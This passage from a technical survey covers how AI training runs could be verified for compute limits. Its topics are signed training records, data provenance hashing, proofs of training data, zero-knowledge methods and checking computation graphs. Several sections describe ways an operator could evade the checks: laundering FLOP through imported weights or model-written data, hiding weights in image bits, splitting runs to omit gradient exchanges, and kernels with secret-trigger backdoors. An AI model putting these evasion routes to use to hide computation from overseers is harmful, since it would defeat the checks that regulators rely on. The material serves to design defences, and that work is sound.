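More detailed records would support other kinds of rules. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the GPU-hours used by every workload, along with its purpose, the model and the data. A rule could then limit the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed record of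 a single training run could contain: the versions of the data, code and supporting software, the training settings, the type of accelerator, the start and end times, and a hash of the finished model. A verifier can check many more things with such a record than with a FLOP total, but the record also reveals more to anyone who reads it.

### Software that signs training records

The best-documented working example is AICert, an open-source program from Mithril Security, a French security company, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM has registers that software can add hashes to but can't simply overwrite. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the process:

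1. AICert sets up a virtual machine on a cloud service. As the machine starts, the TPM's registers record hashes of its software.
2. AICert hashes the training inputs and adds the result to another register.
3. It packages the inputs and trains the model.
4. It hashes the finished weights and adds that result to a register too.
5. It asks the cloud company for a signed statement of all the register values, and turns this into a certificate.

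Anyone with the certificate can check that it came from a genuine TPM running the expected software. If they also have the training data and code, they can hash these and compare the hashes with those in the certificate.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert as a proof of concept. It worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online. No third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested. The cloud company supplies a virtual TPM, so the verifier has to trust that company. AICert therefore suits a developer renting someone else's machines much better than a state running its own.

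According to AICert's technical overview, a certificate shows that particular code ran on particular data, and someone still has to inspect both. A hash of the data doesn't reveal whether it includes copyrighted material. Millet makes a stronger claim in *AICert v1.0*, writing that AICert lets companies prove they didn't train a model on copyrighted or biased data.

The American company EQTY Lab sells a product called Verifiable Compute. EQTY Lab (2024) says the product runs inside the TEEs of Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs, and creates a signed record of all the data and code used to train or run a model. The product can halt a system that fails a required check. Hedera, which operates a public ledger, explains that Verifiable Compute combines the hardware's signed statements into a manifest and timestamps it on the ledger. The timestamp proves that the manifest existed by a certain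 date, but not that it is accurate.

In her talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison described a demonstration by her employer, EQTY Lab. The company recorded the training, tuning and testing of MindEye2, a model that reconstructs images from brain scans. An auditor could check the test results without repeating the work or seeing the model or data. Morrison put the overhead at 10% of the computation. In 2025, according to a press release on Business Wire, the British cloud company SCAN became the first provider to deploy EQTY Lab's product on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. All of these claims come from EQTY Lab and its partners, and MindEye2 is much smaller than a frontier language model.

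Academic prototypes have tried other approaches. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training service where users can upload data and settings but can't run their own code, because arbitrary code might falsify the record. This makes the record easier to trust, but it would be very restrictive for developers of frontier models, who constantly rewrite their training code. The prototype doesn't yet use a TEE. *PAL*M* (2026) does, with an Intel CPU and an H100, and reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has developers add a few lines to their existing training program so that it sends the verifier evidence about the training steps. The program sends this evidence during training because the full proof is too large to store on the training machine. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) addresses joint training by several organisations that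 don't share their data, where any organisation might secretly depart from the agreed method.

A common format for such records is also starting to emerge, though so far for a much simpler task than training. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, defines a signed receipt for one answer from a model. The receipt links the model's identity to hashes of the input and output. A verifier must still check the hardware's attestation separately before trusting the receipt. The draft covers two types of TEE, neither on a GPU. It also assumes a single attestation document for the whole computation, whereas a training cluster would produce thousands.

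## Showing where the training data came from

A cluster's provenance records start when data enters the cluster. If an operator brings in a file that took 10^26 FLOP to produce, the FLOP log omits all of that work unless it also accounts for the file. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. The file might contain half-trained weights, gradients from a second cluster running in parallel, or text written by a larger model.

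A verifier can't ban outside data, because training runs need it and deployed models receive customer messages all day. Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor explain the data or the hardware delay it. They would allow small amounts without an explanation or a delay, as long as the log records the quantity.

### Hashing data on entry

If an auditor is going to explain where the data came from, the interlock hashes each file as it enters and adds the hash and the file's size to the FLOP log as a new source. The log accompanies the results, so a finished model's log lists every outside file that could have influenced it. The auditor inspects the files and signs a statement about each hash, for instance that people wrote the text in the corresponding file. The verifier then matches the hashes in the log with those in the auditor's statements, without seeing the data.

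No auditor could read a whole training set, so Petrie and Aarne suggest checking random portions and tracing them to their sources. This is enough to stop a crude attack in which the operator hides a model's weights in the training set as a block of gibberish. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) takes up about 60 terabytes. The weights of a 400-billion-weight model take up 800 gigabytes, or 1.3% of that, so 350 random samples would have about a 99% chance of hitting the block.

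A more careful operator could scatter the weights through the least significant bits of millions of images, so that every sample looked like an ordinary photograph. The cluster could recompress each image on entry, which would destroy most of the hidden data. The training program would also need a step to extract the weights, and someone checking the program might notice it. Model-written text is harder to deal with because the program trains on it like any other text, with no extraction step.

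### Proving that one document is in the dataset

With a single hash of the whole dataset, an auditor would need all 60 terabytes to check even one document. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose a dataset has four documents, d₁ to d₄, and H is the hash function. The operator hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

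h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Only the root goes into the provenance record. If the auditor asks for the third document, the operator hands over d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor calculates h₃ from the document, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the recorded root, d₃ was the third document in the dataset, and the auditor has learned nothing about the other three except h₄ and h₁₂. For a billion documents, the operator supplies only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, along with the document.

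A hash can still reveal a short or well-known document, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it.

Proving that a document is absent takes a little more work. If the operator sorts the documents by hash before building the tree, it can reveal two neighbouring hashes and show that the absent document's hash would fall between them. But this rules out only an exact copy. Changing one comma gives the document a different hash, so an operator could train on a barely altered version and still prove that the original was missing.

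### Who vouches for the data

A matching hash proves that the auditor inspected the same bytes that entered the cluster. It doesn't show who wrote them or whether the operator had the right to use them. It also doesn't rule out distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, because a file of those answers can be hashed like any other file.

Claims about origin therefore have to come from someone the verifier trusts. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses the example of a hospital whose doctors want answers from a model trained on the hospital's own records. In its design, an authority signs a description of each approved dataset, and the developer proves a link between the model and that description without revealing the records. The signature shows who approved the data, but the proof will still pass if that authority is careless or corrupt.

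The best-known standard format for such claims is C2PA, which uses signed manifests to record who made a media file and how they edited it. A manifest is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it, and researchers have begun to tie similar records to hardware. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), they usually put a hash of the record into a field that attestation reports reserve for outside data. The device's signature then covers the record too, but the verifier still has to trust whoever wrote the record to describe the data truthfully.

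*Atlas* (2025) combines a chain of signed manifests with TEEs in this way. *PAL*M* points out that Atlas leaves the GPU outside the trusted part of the system. It also points out that Atlas hashes whole files, so an attacker could change the data after it is hashed and before the training program reads it. The second weakness matters for large datasets, which don't fit in a TEE's protected memory and have to stay on an ordinary disk.

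PAL*M closes the gap by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL*M instead uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records modulo a large prime q:

MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker can't swap records without changing the product. In tests on an H100, this hashing slowed the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 5.9%. When the dataset was small enough to fit in protected memory and needed only one ordinary hash, the slowdown was about 0.01%. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the program does with it, so jobs that do less computation per record slowed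 by a larger percentage. Calculating statistics about a dataset, for example, took 74% longer.

Both systems leave training across many machines to future work. The multiset hash should suit a cluster, since the operator can multiply the products from different machines to get the hash of the whole dataset. But PAL*M, like the chip companies, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

### Making data wait

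Delaying when files are admitted limits laundering without anyone having to inspect the data. The operator registers a file's hash with an auditor or on a public blockchain, and the interlock admits the file only when enough time has passed since registration. The operator can't avoid the delay by registering early, because it can't hash weights that don't exist yet.

Suppose the hardware stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and makes outside data wait three months. An operator that wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP has to do it in ten runs, carrying the weights from each run to the next. In general, reaching a total of T with a limit of L and a delay of D takes at least

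(T/L − 1) × D

of waiting. Here that is nine waits, or 27 months, plus the time the runs themselves take. Petrie and Aarne give 30 months because they count ten restarts, but the first run doesn't have to wait for anything.

The delay slows down each model without reducing the total amount of training. An operator with several models could keep its cluster busy by training one while the others' weights were held for the delay. The delay also doesn't add the FLOP from earlier runs to the log, so after 27 months, the log for the tenth run would still show only 10^26 FLOP.

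The wait prevents honest developers from using recent data or quickly correcting a mistake in a dataset. They could avoid it by paying an auditor to inspect the urgent files. A checkpoint that returns to the cluster with its signed FLOP log shouldn't have to wait, because the log already accounts for the computation used to produce it.

Much shorter delays might stop two clusters from secretly training one model in parallel. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a few seconds could be enough, and the interlock could impose this delay by holding data in a buffer. If the clusters exchanged gradients after every ten-second step, a five-second delay would make training take 50% longer. But if they exchanged gradients only once every 100 steps, as some decentralised methods do, the same delay would add 0.5%.

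### Small inputs that nobody explains

The main reason for allowing small amounts of unexplained data is that customers won't wait three months for an answer, and no auditor can trace the source of every message they send. Small inputs add up, so the log has to record the size of each one. If each accelerator could take in one megabyte a day, a cluster of 100,000 could take in 100 gigabytes a day, and the operator could import a 400-billion-weight model in eight days. The allowance should therefore cover the whole cluster for the whole run.

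An interlock could keep its log short by putting each day's messages into one hash tree and recording only the root and the total size, instead of listing every message separately. If an auditor later became suspicious, the operator could reveal individual messages and prove that they were in the tree.

A limit on bytes works well against smuggled weights, which are bulky, but less well against compact information that takes a lot of computation to produce, such as the best settings for a training run.

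### Proving which data trained a model

Recording what entered a cluster doesn't show what the model trained on. The operator might load an approved dataset, ignore half of it and train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and proposed the first set of tests for it. The prover gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

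One way to fake a transcript is to work backwards from a finished model and construct innocent-looking data that would have led to the same weights. To prevent this, the prover has to derive the run's random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here r is a 32-bit number that the prover can vary to run several experiments. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, and therefore the initial weights and data order, so the prover can't adjust the data afterwards without restarting training.

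Another test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error. M is normally highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then fades. If the prover invents a checkpoint, this pattern is missing.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, and examined public checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights from Pythia, a family of research models. Their method detected transcripts that joined two unrelated runs or filled a gap with averages of real checkpoints. It also distinguished honest training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Checking 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not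 counting any steps the verifier chose to repeat.

The memory test can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't have the extra documents to test. Larger additions to one part of the run caused an unusual jump in the weights, which the verifier could confirm by repeating that part. Modest additions in a few places would go undetected. The method also requires the prover to hand over its data, weights and code, which a company would resist and a rival state would almost certainly refuse.

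*Training Witnesses* comes closer to solving the problem of extra data. The system records a hash of the data batch for every update to the weights, along with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so the trainer can't insert an undeclared update between them. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change.

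In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this method caught added, removed and substituted data with near certainty when the changes were large enough to affect the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues' tests did not reliably catch the additions. When the 2-billion-weight model was trained on two GPUs, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Anyone checking the record can also ask whether a particular sample was in the training data.

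The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected only by obfuscated code, which is meant to be too tangled to copy or alter. This may be enough for the scientific leaderboard that *Training Witnesses* describes, but a state could assign a team to reverse-engineer the program. The method would be much more useful if the program ran on a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure.

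In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a simpler case, in which a customer sends its own dataset to a cloud company for fine-tuning. The customer already knows where the data came from and wants to know whether the company used it. The company commits to hashes of intermediate results, and a CPU's TEE later repeats a few parts of the computation that the customer picks, so the customer never sees the weights. In a treaty, the prover supplies the data as well as the cluster, so the verifier would need both this kind of check and the auditor's statement about the data.

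### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model and keep both secret. The developer could also combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes.

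The obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image model. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and each of those steps was a larger computation than a VGG-11 step. Fine-tuning is more practical to prove because a developer can leave most of the weights unchanged and prove only the updates to a small add-on.

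Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts a text. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Although the method's name stands for a proof of training, the result shows only how the finished model behaves. An unusually low error on a particular document suggests that the model memorised it, but two models with the same score could have had entirely different training data.

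ZKPROV also avoids proving each training step. Namazi and colleagues describe its guarantee as statistical, meaning that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed dataset. A model trained on both the claimed dataset and a secret one would also meet this guarantee. That might not matter much to a hospital that wants its own records included, but a verifier looking for laundered FLOP needs to know that the model was trained on no other data.

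### Text written by models

Even a perfect proof of training data leaves open how much computation went into the data. Suppose a developer uses a teacher model with 400 billion weights to write a trillion tokens, then trains a student with 8 billion weights on them. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token and generating text takes about two. If the teacher itself trained on 15 trillion tokens, the student's total depends heavily on what the rule includes:

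| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Also generating the text | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Also training the teacher | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The last figure is nearly 800 times the first. The FLOP log would automatically give the last figure if the teacher model generated the text inside the cluster and its weights arrived with their signed log. It would give the first figure if the text arrived as an ordinary file.

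European regulators have had to decide which computation to include in a model's training total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. They warn that synthetic data blurs the boundary between training a model and using one. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. One objection from industry is that developers discard much of the synthetic text they generate, so the computation used to produce it has no clear connection with the final dataset.

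Enforcing such a rule on outside data is difficult because auditors can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a passage. The web also contains a lot of model-written text, which developers collect whether they want it or not. An old date is better evidence than writing style. If an independent archive held a copy of a page in 2015, no modern language model wrote it. Auditors could therefore accept old text and concentrate on newer material. A sensible rule would probably exempt text that anyone can download and count text that the developer, or someone working for it, generated on purpose.

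### Data produced during the run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most of the data doesn't exist when the run begins, so the operator can't commit to it in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol therefore doesn't apply to this kind of training.

Showing where the training data came from is relatively easy for a FLOP count if all the computation happens inside the cluster. The log already includes the accelerators that generate the attempts. Only the tasks and scoring programs come from outside, and an auditor can inspect those before the run.

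The source of the training data is harder to show when other machines generate the model's attempts at problems. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on attempts at mathematics and programming problems from a network of outside workers, which downloaded the latest weights and sent back their results. The training system typically rejected attempts from outdated weights, so attempts delayed by even a day would probably have been useless. The workers would have to join the cluster with their own interlocks, or the log would not include their computation.

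Researchers can check which model produced an attempt. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which each worker sends a four-byte sketch for every token, calculated from 32 of the largest values inside the model. A validator with the same weights can recompute the sketches and compare them, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. This stops a worker from using old or modified weights, but it doesn't show how many failed attempts the worker discarded.

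Scores can also bring in computation done outside the cluster. Suppose a 400-billion-weight model outside the cluster grades a billion attempts of 2,000 tokens each as right or wrong. The grades take up only 125 megabytes, which might fit within an allowance for unexplained data, but producing them takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier should therefore require any model used for scoring to run inside the cluster. Scoring programs that only run tests or compare answers could stay outside because they use so little computation.

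### Auditing a dataset that has to stay secret

According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, with a deadline of August 2027 for models already on the market. A summary reveals little, and outsiders cannot check it against the files the developer used. If the developer also published the root of a hash tree built from those files, an auditor could later check the files against the root and compare them with the summary.

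The auditor would still see some of the data, and a company might not accept even that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that keeps all of it hidden. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents from a given publisher, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. Like the other zero-knowledge methods, the initial proof of training takes too much computation, so ZkAudit isn't yet practical for a frontier model.

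A TEE could answer broader questions more efficiently. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which a language model reads private documents inside a TEE. The TEE signs a statement that links the output to hashes of the model, its instructions and the documents. Both sides could agree on a model and ask it to look for, say, instructions for making weapons, and only the answer would leave the TEE. The statement proves which model gave the answer, but the model could still be wrong, and the dataset's owner could plant text to mislead it. The design includes a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make the model more robust, but a treaty verifier would want to test it against people trying hard to fool it.

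The owner could also show the TEE a harmless dataset and train on another. To prevent this, the root of the hash tree in the TEE's statement has to match the root that the interlocks recorded when the data entered the cluster. As with claims about FLOP totals, the parties have to limit how many questions the verifier can ask.

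## Checking the global computation graph before training starts

A FLOP log and a list of file hashes show how much computation went into a model and what data the cluster had available, but not what the cluster did with the data. To fill that gap, an operator could describe the whole computation, and a verifier could check the description against the rules before training starts. Petrie and Aarne call such a description a static declaration. In a dynamic declaration, the operator instead declares each operation as an accelerator performs it. Researchers have already analysed similar descriptions for models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they were looking for programming errors. The guarantee processors that would hold an operator to its description are still only a design.

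### What the graph contains

The description is a computation graph. Each node is an operation on a block of data, such as multiplying two matrices, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second uses the first one's result. The global computation graph covers every accelerator in the cluster and every transfer of data between them. A verifier can follow the arrows backwards from a finished model to find all the operations and inputs that contributed to it.

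The graph of a large run would be enormous if written out in full. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small accelerator programs) a second and that describing each one takes a kilobyte. The graph for 100,000 accelerators would then grow by a gigabyte a second, or about 4.7 petabytes over a 54-day run. Ten kernels a second is probably too low, since a single layer of a model involves dozens of operations.

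A description made in advance can be much shorter. Training repeats nearly the same step many times, so the operator can describe one step and give the number of repetitions. Many accelerators also run the same program on different data, so the description needs to include that program only once, along with a list of which accelerators exchange data.

### From model code to accelerator programs

Developers rarely write the graph by hand. They usually write the model in Python with PyTorch or JAX, the two main frameworks for training, and software turns the code into a program for each accelerator:

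1. The developer writes the model as if it would run on one enormous accelerator. A layer might be a single line that multiplies X by W.
2. The framework traces the code. It runs the code with placeholders that have a size and number format but no values, and records each operation.
3. The framework translates this record into an intermediate form such as StableHLO, which has a fixed vocabulary of standard operations. StableHLO defines each value exactly once, so a verifier can always find the operation that produced it.
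4. A compiler divides the arrays among the accelerators, following the developer's instructions, and inserts the transfers that this makes necessary.
5. The compiler merges neighbouring operations to save time and produces the kernels that each accelerator will run.

The graph after step 4 is the most useful for a verifier because it includes the transfers and still consists mostly of recognisable operations. After step 5, one kernel may perform several operations. Developers also write their own kernels for speed, and these can appear in the graph as a name with no visible contents.

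The trace may also be incomplete. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *TrainVerify* that PyTorch's usual tools record only the forward pass. To get a graph of a full training step, they had to reconstruct the backward pass and add the weight updates and measurements such as the overall size of the gradients. Their tool also doesn't work directly with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, where engineers write the parallel code themselves instead of having a compiler generate it from a graph. Lu and colleagues suggest tracing that code and adding the missing information by hand or automatically.

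### Counting the operations in one multiplication

Suppose a layer multiplies a 4,096 × 8,192 matrix X by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix W. Each entry of the result Y takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, and Y has 4,096 × 8,192 entries. The layer therefore costs

2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP

A verifier can calculate this from the sizes in the graph, without seeing any of the numbers in the matrices.

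Now suppose the operator splits the work over four accelerators. It cuts X into four blocks of 2,048 columns and W into four blocks of 2,048 rows, and each accelerator multiplies one pair of blocks:

Pᵢ = XᵢWᵢ, at a cost of 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP

The four costs add up to 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP, as before. Each Pᵢ is the same size as Y, but its entries are only part of the sums they should be. To get the right answer, the accelerators have to exchange their results and add them:

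Y = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄

A smaller example shows what happens if the program omits this exchange. Multiplying the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If four accelerators each calculate one product and never exchange them, the first passes 5 to the next layer and the second passes 12, when each should pass 70. With the same error in the full-size layer, the FLOP count would still match, because the exchange accounts for only three of the roughly 16,000 operations behind each entry.

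Missing exchanges also matter for a FLOP limit. With the exchange, 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP contribute to each accelerator's copy of Y, compared with only 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each Pᵢ without it. An operator could exploit this by declaring one large training run as four separate runs and leaving out the gradient exchanges between them. The total would match the hardware's count, but each declared model would appear to have used a quarter of the real computation. To prevent this, the interlocks would have to block any transfer that isn't in the graph.

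To find the total for a whole run, the verifier counts the FLOP in one step and multiplies by the number of steps. For example, at six FLOP per weight per token, a model with 400 billion weights that trains on 16 million tokens per step takes 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP per step. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 937,500 steps, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The graph may give a higher figure than this estimate, because engineers often save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them raises the total by about a third, so the rule should specify whether repeated work counts.

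### Checks a verifier could run

The same graph can support several kinds of rule.

| Rule | What the verifier checks in the graph |
|---|---|
| FLOP limit | The total cost of all operations that lead to the finished weights |
| Limit on accelerators | The number of devices whose results can reach the finished weights |
| Permitted operations | Every operation is on an approved list |
| Required evaluations | At agreed points, a test runs on the current weights and its score goes into a signed record |
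| Declared inputs | Every path traced backwards ends at a listed file, a signed checkpoint or a random number generator with a declared seed |

A verifier who traces only the input files can miss data stored in the graph itself. For example, an operator could store the weights of an earlier model there as a constant. Large constants should therefore count as external data and be hashed like any other file.

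*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed the evaluation rule, which would require sufficiently large runs to include a standard set of tests in the training graph. The verifier could follow the graph's arrows to confirm that the tests use the model being trained and not a weaker substitute. It would have to check separately whether the tests were good and whether the training data included the answers.

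Petrie and Aarne also hope to detect whether a workload involves gradient descent or reinforcement learning, and how long a model's chains of thought are. Gradient descent has a recognisable structure in a single graph, but an operator could divide it between two jobs. The first could calculate gradients and export them as "analysis results", and the second could subtract one file from another. Neither graph would contain a complete training step, so the verifier would have to join the graphs by matching the hashes of the first job's outputs with those of the second job's inputs.

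These checks are still mostly plans. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating a language for describing workloads and a system for checking that the hardware follows the description would take about 20 person-years. They estimate about four more for tools that translate kernels into the language, another four for basic checks, such as counting FLOP and linked accelerators, and at least ten to explore more sophisticated checks.

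### Proving that the parallel program matches the original

A model written for one hypothetical accelerator is much easier to inspect than a program divided among thousands of real ones. If a tool can prove that the two are equivalent, a verifier can do most of its inspection on the simpler version.

Engineers want the same proof because it could catch bugs in parallel training. Lu and colleagues found 79 such bugs in the histories of three systems that are either widely used or built for research. These bugs often don't cause a crash, and training appears normal while the model learns the wrong thing. Comparing numerical results doesn't reliably find them, because adding the same numbers in a different order produces slightly different rounding errors.

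TrainVerify avoids the rounding problem by replacing the numbers with algebraic symbols. If f is the original model and g is the parallel version, it tries to prove that

f(x) = g(x) for every possible input x

The tool uses a record of how the framework divided each array, which Lu and colleagues call the array's lineage. The lineage might specify that two pieces are halves to be joined or partial results to be added. For each stage of the computation, the tool works out an algebraic expression for each version and gives both expressions to a solver, which either proves that they always agree or finds an input for which they don't.

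Lu and colleagues give an example with four GPUs, numbered 0 to 3. GPUs 2 and 3 process the second half of a batch and calculate the partial gradients r₂ and r₃. The correct gradient for that half is r₂ + r₃. If a faulty setting removes the exchange between these two GPUs, GPU 2 continues with r₂ alone and the proof fails. The proof also fails if the program adds the results from all four GPUs, because GPUs 0 and 1 process the first half of the batch.

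Real matrices have too many entries to represent with symbols, so TrainVerify shrinks them. Every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula, and Lu and colleagues proved that a result for suitably chosen small matrices extends to the full-size ones. The small matrices must keep the important structure. For instance, the dimension a multiplication sums over must have at least two entries, or there would be no addition to check.

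*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster tool called Scalify. It puts both programs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups different expressions with the same meaning. It then applies rewriting rules, such as the rule that adding the partial products of a divided matrix gives the full product. If the programs' final outputs are then in the same group, the programs are equivalent. Scalify analyses the model one layer at a time and reuses its results for identical layers.

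| Model | Tool | Task in the graph | Devices in the plan | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TrainVerify | Training | 512 GPUs | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | TrainVerify | Training | 8,192 GPUs | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | TrainVerify | Training | 2,048 GPUs | 9 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Scalify | Running a trained model | 32 accelerator cores | 2 min 37 s |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Scalify | Running a trained model | 32 accelerator cores | 3 min 1 s |

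The times aren't directly comparable, because TrainVerify analysed complete training steps and much larger clusters. Scalify ran on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, while TrainVerify used a 32-core server with 1.34 terabytes. A small guarantee processor couldn't run either tool at these sizes, so the check would need a separate trusted machine. That machine could sign the result without revealing the graph to the verifier.

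TrainVerify caught all 14 bugs that Lu and colleagues recreated from earlier systems, and found three new kinds of fault in the framework they built it on. Scalify caught 17 of 19 recreated bugs and missed two that arose outside the stage that produces the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software.

Later work compares programs with less in common. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) describes Emerge, which compares versions of the same model from two software libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. Emerge runs both versions, looks for places where their values match, and proposes rewrite rules to explain the matches. It proves each rule algebraically if it can, and otherwise tests it on random inputs. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems that the libraries' developers confirmed.

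Some errors don't appear in the graph. For example, two accelerators might read and write the same memory in the wrong order even though the graph is correct. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) presents a tool that searches for such timing bugs, using a language model to predict which orders of events are likely to cause them. The tool found 2.9 times as many of these bugs as the best existing one. Its tests reached an average of 91.6% of the programs' branches, and the rest would be an obvious place to hide something from a verifier.

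### When the author of the graph is trying to cheat

These tools are designed for programmers who want the right answer. TrainVerify treats the original model as the specification, so it would accept a correct parallel version of a forbidden model. An equivalence proof therefore helps a verifier only if the verifier also checks the original model against the rules.

An adversary could also add work that doesn't affect the declared outputs. For example, the parallel program could train the declared model correctly while also training a second model, and its declared outputs would still match those of the original program. A verifier would also have to count the FLOP in the parallel graph and reject any operation that doesn't contribute to a declared output.

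The supporting information needs checking too. If the operator supplies a false lineage, the tool might base its proof on the assumption that two accelerators start with identical data when they don't. TrainVerify also lets users approve deliberate approximations. For example, some systems restrict which machines can process a token to reduce network traffic, and TrainVerify can replace that part of the program with the exact version before checking it. This is sensible for an engineer who knows about the difference, but a verifier would have to approve each replacement, because the checked program differs slightly from the one that will run.

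Kernels are the largest gap. TrainVerify does not check that a kernel labelled as matrix multiplication actually multiplies matrices, and Emerge uses only random tests for kernels it can't analyse. An adversary could write a kernel that behaves normally unless its input begins with a secret 64-bit pattern. A billion random tests would have less than one chance in ten billion of triggering the abnormal behaviour.

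AI may make it practical to prove that kernels are correct. *LARK* (2026) describes AI agents that write these proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The workloads include matrix multiplication and a common form of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The experiments capped spending at $50 to $200 per verification, depending on the AI model and the task. At the $200 cap, attempts on 1,000 kernels would cost at most $200,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. The operator could supply the proofs, because the verifier can check them without trusting their author. The verifier would still have to trust the software that translates each kernel into Lean, and agree that the proved statement is the one that matters.

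Detection rates such as 17 out of 19 are weak evidence of how well a tool would resist an adversary, because an operator with a copy of the tool could keep changing its program until it passed. Soundness is more important, and it means that the tool never approves two programs that differ. Zulkifli and colleagues say that Scalify is sound but not complete, so it may fail to approve a correct program. For a verifier, this is better than the reverse, since an honest operator can rewrite its program or ask for a new rule. However, soundness depends on every rewriting rule being correct, and someone would have to audit about 6,500 lines of Scalify's rules and supporting code.

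### Programs that depend on their data

A static declaration works best when the accelerators perform the same operations whatever the data contains, but in many current models the operations depend on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Petrie and Aarne say that a standard static graph can't describe this routing in advance.

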